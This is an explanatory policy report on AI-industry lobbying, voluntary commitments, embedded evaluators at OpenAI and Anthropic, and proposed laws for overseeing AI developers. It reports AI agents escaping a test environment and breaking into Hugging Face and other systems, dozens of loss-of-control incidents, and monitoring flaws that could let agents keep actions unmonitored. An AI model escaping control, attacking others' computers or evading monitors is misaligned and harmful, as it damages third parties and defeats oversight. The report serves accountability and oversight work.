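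The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who later supported state AI rules that the group's funders opposed. But a group that wants little regulation needs fewer allies than one that wants a new law. A federal bill has to pass both houses of Congress and usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority can block or weaken it.

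### Promises without an enforcer

Governments have often accepted promises from AI companies while legislation was stalled. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments on matters such as testing models and protecting them from theft. Sixteen companies eventually signed. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored their conduct on a detailed rubric, with results ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, all scored at least 60%.

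Those scores rest on public information, so a low one could mean that a company broke its promise or kept it without telling anyone. Apple had also signed a year after the first companies. The commitments were often too vague to make clear what a company had to do. The White House had set up no way to monitor them, whereas even Responsible Care required a yearly report from each member.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic voluntarily made its best-known promise, to pause the development of more dangerous models if it couldn't make them adequately safe. In February 2026 it removed that unconditional pledge. Under the new version, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

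That argument has some merit, for the same reason that a single chemical company gains little by spending money to improve the whole industry's reputation. But Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the pledge. It gave up the pledge as competition was making it harder to keep, and no outside body could enforce it.

Promises that companies later withdraw can also affect legislation. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues worried that Anthropic's policy and the 2023 commitments were setting the agenda for regulation. If legislators write a modest law because companies have already promised to do more, the public loses protection when a company withdraws its promise.

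On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits, according to Infobae. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no legal force, so companies that ignore it face no penalty under the accord.

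Outside audits go further than the 2023 commitments, but Responsible Care's certifiers and Gujarat's auditors achieved little while the firms they checked were paying them. The accord's auditors would need the backing of a government agency, as the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations has that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or at least insurers or customers who cared about the result.

### Weaker rules, or rules that hurt rivals

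AI companies are accused of weakening rules that would protect the public. Leading developers are also accused of nearly the opposite, exaggerating the dangers of AI to obtain strict rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

The companies' own conduct provides plenty of support for the first accusation. The industry tried and failed to persuade Congress to stop states from regulating AI, according to Fakti.bg's *AI firms spend record amounts on lobbying in US* (2026). Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

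David Sacks, a venture capitalist then advising Trump on AI, made the second accusation in October 2025, when he said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for state laws that hurt startups. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar charge in 2023 against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta was releasing open models, which anyone could download and modify. A rule that made developers responsible for every later use would be especially hard on companies that release open models, because they can't recall a model once people have copied it.

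Compliance costs could favor large AI developers over small ones. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.02% of its revenue on compliance, while a startup with $20 million spends half. But an exemption for small companies largely removes the problem. Amodei replied to Sacks that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue. He added that Anthropic sold its models to startups and had no interest in harming them.

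That reply deals with startups better than with larger competitors. One former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that big companies might want the law to require what they already do, so that competitors would have to spend money catching up. Dickinson also warns that hasty legislation can expose the public to capture. But *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is itself sceptical of a central AI regulator, observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing regulation instead of seeking new barriers.

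*Reverse regulatory capture* describes how an industry can use accusations of capture to discredit rules it dislikes. Sacks and LeCun both belonged to circles with a commercial interest in lighter regulation. That is as good a reason to check their claims as Anthropic's business interests are to check its warnings, though it doesn't mean Sacks and LeCun are wrong.

### Telling self-interest from sincere concern

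Most positions in this dispute fit both a selfish motive and a sincere one. Anthropic, for example, lobbies on export controls. Tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China could keep dangerous capabilities from a rival state, and would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Nvidia can say that selling chips abroad keeps other countries dependent on American technology, and it earns money from the sales.

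A company's support for a rule is better evidence of concern if the rule burdens the company more than it burdens its rivals. A developer that already publishes its safety tests gives up little by supporting a law that requires publication. It would give up much more by supporting a law that let an agency delay its next model, especially if smaller competitors were exempt. Support is also better evidence if it continues once the rule begins to interfere with a product. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge counts against the company on this point, although a rule that bound every developer would address its objection to stopping alone.

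A similar test applies to opponents of regulation. Companies that object to different rules in every state may sincerely want to avoid duplicated work, in which case they should accept a federal law that protects the public at least as well as the state rules do. If they oppose that law too, avoiding duplicated work was probably not their main concern.

Private records would be the most useful evidence. Researchers could compare what lobbyists asked for in meetings with what their companies said in public and what engineers told managers about the risks. Boeing's emails provided this kind of evidence, but investigators obtained them only after two crashes.

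### Applying the test for capture

Carpenter and Moss require a definition of the public interest that someone could prove wrong. "Safe AI" is too vague to meet that standard. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 goals for regulation, although preventing harm came up as a goal in 15 of the 17 interviews. A usable definition might be the prompt reporting of serious accidents by developers to a public agency. Researchers could then check whether a policy made such reporting less likely.

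The campaign to block state AI laws meets the intent requirement for capture, since the industry openly sought that result. But Congress refused to block the laws, so the legislative campaign was at most an attempt at capture. Trump later signed an executive order against state AI laws, which moved federal policy in the industry's direction. His administration had its own reasons for wanting fewer rules, and it is hard to say how much of the change came from lobbying.

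Europe may offer a better place to test for capture. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say that successive drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI grew weaker, until protections for human rights became optional. Companies took part in the drafting. A researcher could compare each draft with the changes companies had requested and check whether governments or civil society groups had requested the same changes. Until someone does this, the weakening of the code is a plausible but unproven case of capture.

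The charge that safety rules protect leading developers from competition is less well supported. Anthropic did campaign for regulation, but its critics would also have to show that the resulting rules harmed the public by excluding competitors. The high cost of chips and staff already keeps most companies from training the most capable models, so a shortage of new competitors wouldn't show that regulation was the cause.

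### Pressure from the government

A regulator can also favour the politicians in power over the public. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026). Fakti.bg reported that the government used export controls, which governments normally use to limit the technology companies send abroad.

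Officials may have had good reason to stop the launch, and an agency needs to be able to delay dangerous products. But being able to do so at short notice also gives the government a lot of leverage over the company. Suppose two models show the same ability to break into computer networks, and officials delay only the one whose maker has criticised the president. Outsiders could detect the unfairness only if they could see both models' test results and the standard officials applied.

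Favouritism could also help a company. Elon Musk, whose company xAI joined the White House Accord, put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit. An official considering whether to delay an xAI model would know how much Musk had spent, though the spending doesn't show that xAI has received lenient treatment.

Other groups may pressure a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that AI threatens the income of lawyers, media companies, health-care providers and universities, among others. These groups could use a central AI agency to protect their businesses in the name of safety.

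Carpenter and Moss's test is designed to detect pressure from the regulated industry, so it would not identify a regulator that obeyed the president. Pressure from industry and pressure from the president also need different remedies. A fixed term of office can protect an official from an angry president, but the official may still hope for a job at an AI company. Banning such jobs would not protect an official whom the president can dismiss, as Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025.

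## Outside evaluators inside OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

The White House Accord left AI companies to decide which outsiders would check them and what those outsiders could see. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, nearly the same access as its own risk assessors. In November OpenAI announced narrower agreements with four organisations. The industry calls such outsiders embedded evaluators because they work inside an AI company with access to its internal systems and staff. That summer, both companies' AI systems had broken into other organisations' computers.

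### Incidents that came out late

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. An agent is an AI system that can carry out tasks on its own for long periods. The attack lasted more than two days, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident.

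Boeing and Chubu Electric withheld facts from their regulators, whereas OpenAI apparently didn't know what its agents were doing. It later admitted that it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). An overseer who relies on a company's reports, however honest, won't learn about incidents the company hasn't noticed.

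OpenAI and outside researchers found more cases as they went through the agents' past activity. One involved an Australian government website, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic and Meta also found that their systems had hacked into places without authorization. In September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

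### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, and sued on 16 November. California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

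The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material, including "self-serving blog posts", and gave the state a few dozen partly redacted messages to outsiders. California says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

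OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. It said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has found, and that it had engaged constructively with Bonta's office. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

California alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's law against unfair and fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) lists two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the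 penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company that investors valued at $500 billion a year earlier. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. The state also wants an order to stop the alleged conduct, which could cost OpenAI far more if it restricted how the company tests its models.

The number 80 is hard to interpret without details, because outsiders can't tell whether most of the incidents resembled the Hugging Face attack or were agents opening web pages they had no permission to open. A high count may also come from a thorough search. If two companies each have 100 incidents, and one finds 80 of them while the other finds 5, the company that searched harder looks sixteen times as dangerous. Penalising companies for the count alone would discourage them from looking. The obstruction claim doesn't have this problem, because searching thoroughly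 doesn't excuse a company for hiding what it finds.

OpenAI may also have had an ordinary legal reason to say little, since whatever it gave investigators could become evidence against it. Japanese utilities resisted new nuclear safety rules partly because they feared the rules would strengthen residents' lawsuits.

### Two investigations at OpenAI

Some researchers saw far more of OpenAI's records than California says it received, because the company invited them in. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face attack. They initially had two days on site and eventually six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

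METR reported in August that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Three people reading one a minute for eight hours a day would get through only 8,640, or about 12%, in the six days available. The researchers therefore gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The public still learned much more about the attack from their report than it could have learned from outside.

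Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood also each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The researchers had escorts on site and used devices that never left the premises. They found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting the safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

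An outsider testing a finished model would have had little chance of finding these faults, because the monitoring system runs inside OpenAI. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood couldn't independently disclose what it had removed, so readers couldn't tell whether the redactions hid a technical detail or an important finding.

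### What the new agreements allow

METR had wanted firmer arrangements for years. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it described its earlier work with AI companies as pilots without formal agreements or commitments on access. Better terms became possible on 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators with access like an employee's and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

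Reuters reported in October that, during negotiations, OpenAI and Anthropic both sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. OpenAI's published principles for its assessors also included time to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit. But without a deadline, a company could postpone an embarrassing report for as long as the repairs took.

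*Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, says Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on and settled on three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report on these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can challenge the redactions publicly. The highest tier has the same publication rights and gives evaluators access similar to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator in it when Anthropic announced the scheme on 15 October.

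OpenAI announced its agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. The table compares two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task | Models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
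| People and time | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Mainly people on an approved list | People OpenAI has approved |
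| Publication | No approval needed | Two reports, with limits on using what staff say | Own report, but no results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute publicly | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information; Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions |

METR's other assignment, at OpenAI, is to look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and receives rewards for success. METR sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI has agreed to. OpenAI acknowledged that this was less than METR had proposed. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

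Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its research is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of its findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire may help make OpenAI's models safer by helping the company debug them, but that is a different job from telling the public whether the models are dangerous.

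An unusual rule in Apollo's agreement limits what it can publish from conversations. If an engineer tells Apollo that a team switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for example from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions, but can't repeat what the engineer said. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors as fact, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish the kind of evidence that exposed TEPCO and Chubu, where insiders knew things that weren't in the documents the regulator had seen.

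### The September promise and the minimum conditions

OpenAI's first agreements don't deliver what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She thought interviews mattered because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed.

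OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Transluce plans a broader assessment in early 2027, although the two sides haven't settled the details. It would be unfair to treat a first phase as the final arrangement, but Altman did not mention a first phase with narrower access in his promise, at least as news reports quoted it.

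A stricter standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people have signed. It sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent, keep editorial control and have no other significant business with the company.
2. The company embeds several organisations with different expertise.
3. Evaluators can speak freely to the board and publish their findings, with redactions only for a limited time and for specified reasons.
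4. The company can't retaliate over unflattering results, and evaluators can count on funding even after publishing them.
5. Evaluators have the same access as senior employees doing comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

Some signatories head evaluation organisations and would benefit from easier access and secure funding. Others are academics, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The conditions also match much of what went wrong in other industries.

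Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to meeting the letter's condition on access. But METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, and the letter's only exception is for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. A model's architecture can affect how easily people can monitor what it is doing, though someone studying its behavior may not need the full design. Only one evaluator had this level of access at Anthropic.

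OpenAI has more variety, with four organisations examining different problems. Transluce can also take complaints directly to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which will receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. The committee will at least hear about some of the company's safety tests from people who don't work for its chief executive, whereas Boeing's board learned about its aircraft mostly from managers.

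The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious weakness in Transluce's terms. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, in the year's most serious known incident, ran on experimental models. A report limited to released products could have left those models out.

### Three dismissals

Two of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October link their dismissal to their contacts with evaluators. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that the company told him verbally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing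 the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied leaking any and called the stated grounds a pretext, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that all three mishandled sensitive information outside established procedures. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the company also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. OpenAI agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators.

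Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter, and privacy or legal advice may keep OpenAI from explaining more. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

Apollo's terms, announced six weeks later, may add to that caution. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Boeing's designees faced a similar barrier when the FAA's delegation scheme put company managers between them and the agency. Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Only METR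 is likely to find out whether they do so when the information is embarrassing.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed published findings concern Anthropic's use of AI to develop new AI models. If this makes development much faster, dangerous abilities could appear before the company has safeguards for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. The work took 11 weeks and began before Amodei's promise. Anthropic says it is separate from the embedded programme.

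METR had data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributed roughly 80% of the increase in pace to AI.

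Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 times, but METR calculated 1.9 times on the company's benchmark index because it could include newer, unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty (METR's 95% range is 1.5 to 2.8), but it shows how an outsider who sees only released products can underestimate a company's progress.

METR could also discount some of the evidence it saw. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. Employees had put little effort into them, and a company doesn't develop models 12 times as fast just because each person feels 12 times as productive. A programmer who finishes her code sooner may still have to wait weeks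 for a training run.

Anthropic had also set a threshold meant to give early warning of such acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. After reading her colleagues' report, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the threshold appeared to have been crossed (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

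Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and describe in general terms what kind was missing. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the acceleration would have been commercially harmful and would have helped other developers go faster.

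His argument has some force, because publishing a method for faster AI development could increase the danger METR was studying. Withholding it also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors. A second evaluator with the same access could test METR's reading of the evidence without making the evidence public, much as Gujarat's backcheckers repeated the auditors' measurements. This would be especially useful because METR reported that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

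### Whom the evaluators depend on

METR and Transluce avoid the most obvious conflict of interest by refusing payment for these assessments. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI pays for computing and provides equipment and workspace. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement. Refusing payment is a valuable safeguard, since auditors in Gujarat wrote false reports for the plants that paid them, but it leaves evaluators dependent on donors. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that money is, as always, part of the problem.

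Commercial evaluators have closer ties to the companies. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture for its work as an evaluator, and the two already had a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The joint group conflicts with the Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business. It also fits poorly with Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), which says evaluators need independence from the company. Accenture's staff may do excellent technical work, but a critical report could jeopardize a relationship worth much more than the evaluation fee. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down. An evaluator that might later sell itself to the company it evaluates has a reason to stay on good terms with that company.

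Personal ties are harder to assess in such a small field. In 2022, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The connection is old and indirect, and it doesn't show that METR has favoured Anthropic.

METR's published judgements suggest that Anthropic hasn't captured it. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR also criticised the company's employee survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Anthropic nevertheless gave METR more access that autumn, which it probably wouldn't have done if it wanted only favourable reviews.

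One company's tolerance is still a weak guarantee, because evaluators need to be invited back. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights after its current review, and Transluce hopes for a larger assignment in 2027. An evaluator in this position can please the company without lying, by choosing an uncontroversial question, describing a fault mildly or waiting for one more piece of evidence. Editing creates similar opportunities. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of its Opus 5.5 evaluation, though METR had to sign off on the final text.

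Gujarat made auditors less dependent on the plants they audited by assigning them to plants at random. OpenAI and Anthropic choose their evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the individual Transluce employees who work on site. Companies have some reason to be careful about whom they let in, since evaluators could take secrets to a rival.

Even a fully independent evaluator has to work with immature methods. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) quotes Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who said it was very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

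METR can't require a company to fix the problems it finds, unlike the bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares it. METR can tell the public that Anthropic may have crossed its early-warning threshold, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

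## Laws and proposals for overseeing AI developers, tested against the cases

METR's findings are not binding, but a law can attach duties and penalties to an outsider's report. By December 2026, California had a law on advanced AI models in force, New York's was weeks from taking effect, and the European Union had gained the power to enforce its own. Congress had passed nothing comparable. Most of these laws and bills rely on arrangements tried in other industries, so the older cases give some idea of which parts are likely to work.

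### What the laws and bills require

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share much of their wording. Both laws require the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to send the state a confidential summary every three months of the risks from models they use internally.

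The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026. Under the bill, the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations" to judge whether the biggest developers' safety measures are adequate.

| Law or bill | Main demands on developers | Status in December 2026 |
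| --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, quarterly summaries of internal risks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for some whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same, plus registration and incident reports within 72 hours, but no whistleblower protection | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for the riskiest general-purpose models | Risk assessment, reports of serious incidents, a detailed report when a model goes on the market | Duties began in August 2025, enforcement powers in August 2026 |
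| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Safety framework, yearly audit, incident reports within 72 hours; for the biggest, an assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | House bill, which Trahan is rewriting |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Ability to shut a system down, incident reports within 15 days | House bill, in committee |

The FRONTIER Act would place its heaviest duties on developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. As introduced, it would also stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports. The state laws it targets include SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's closely related SB 315, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

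The House referred the bill to two committees in July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In November Trahan published an outline under which stricter state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter, a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises. Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

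Other proposals rely more on private bodies. California's SB 813, as first written in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, proposed a public register of AI auditors. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body.

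### Who picks and pays the auditor

Auditors in Gujarat filed false reports much less often under a scheme in which the plants they audited no longer chose or paid them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would have every large developer choose and pay an outside auditor to check once a year whether it had followed its own framework. The biggest developers would also choose and pay a licensed verifier to judge whether that framework was good enough.

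The developer couldn't tie the auditor's fee to the audit's result, and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Gujarat's original rules also had formal safeguards, but auditors still filed false reports.

Some of the bill's other provisions are more promising. The verifier would send its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer would have no formal chance to edit it first. Commerce could order another assessment to reproduce the findings, which could work like a backcheck if officials ordered these assessments at random and not only after accidents. Commerce would also have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had passed proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored the warning.

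The threat of losing a licence may be a weak deterrent, because catastrophes are rare. Suppose a verifier earns $20 million a year from one developer and would lose the contract by being strict. If it is lenient, it has a 2% chance each year of a visible failure that would cost it a licence worth $200 million. Its expected loss from leniency is $4 million a year, much less than the $20 million it keeps. The bill also shields licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone proves wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a merely careless verifier would risk its licence but wouldn't have to compensate the victims.

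Supporters argue in Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, that it is better to license verifiers than to write detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, which campaigns for such verifiers, wants them to compete. Competition could improve their methods, but it could also reward lenient verifiers, as it could among Europe's car-testing services.

Developers can reasonably object to assigned auditors because they would have to show trade secrets to a firm they hadn't chosen. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry had already complained about a milder version, calling it an "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft. Commerce could still assign each developer a verifier from the licensed list for a few years at a time, let the developer object to a specific conflict of interest, and pay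 the verifier a fixed fee out of charges on all large developers. The bill already charges them to fund a federal register.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

At TEPCO and Chubu Electric, insiders revealed the false data. The AI laws are meant to make companies report their own failures, but they differ on which ones. As passed in 2025, SB 53 counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or bodily injury, although it also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they attacked Hugging Face. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control.

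The AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the attack, which began in a test that used an unreleased model. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. It excludes incidents during structured testing and systems that a company doesn't offer to others, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

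A shorter deadline wouldn't have helped much either. OpenAI disclosed the breach the day after it worked out that its agents were probably responsible, well within the 72 hours that the FRONTIER Act would allow. By then the attack had been over for a week. Under the bill, the 72 hours start when a developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, so a company that monitors its agents badly gets more time. Kwon and Casper suggest requiring records that outsiders can audit, which would let them look for incidents the company had missed.

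SB 53 requires an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns and protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Those provisions might not protect an engineer on another team who noticed that colleagues had switched off a monitor. The RAISE Act has no equivalent provisions, and the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no section on whistleblowers. The public, presumably including employees, could use the FRONTIER Act's confidential reporting channel, but Commerce would have to review developers' reports and no others.

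Companies worry that staff will leak trade secrets and call it whistleblowing. Letting employees report confidentially to a government agency addresses most of that concern, provided the agency doesn't reveal the employee's name to the company, as Japanese officials revealed Kei Sugaoka's.

### Examiners inside the company

Bank supervision appears to reduce risk, but Silicon Valley Bank's examiners knew about many of its weaknesses for more than a year without getting them fixed. None of the AI laws or bills in the table stations government examiners inside a developer. The FRONTIER Act would give private verifiers access to unredacted records, systems and staff on request.

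The bill has deadlines that the bank's examiners lacked:

1. The developer has 14 days after receiving a report to tell the verifier how it will fix the problems.
2. The verifier has seven days to say whether the plan is adequate.
3. Commerce must receive the developer's response, including the verifier's opinion, within 30 days of the report.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

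A developer could meet every deadline and still reject the verifier's advice. The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to respond, but none for disagreeing with the verifier. Commerce could, however, write rules on when corrective action is compulsory. The Secretary could suspend a model only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer with serious but slower problems, like those at Silicon Valley Bank a year before it failed, might therefore face no penalty.

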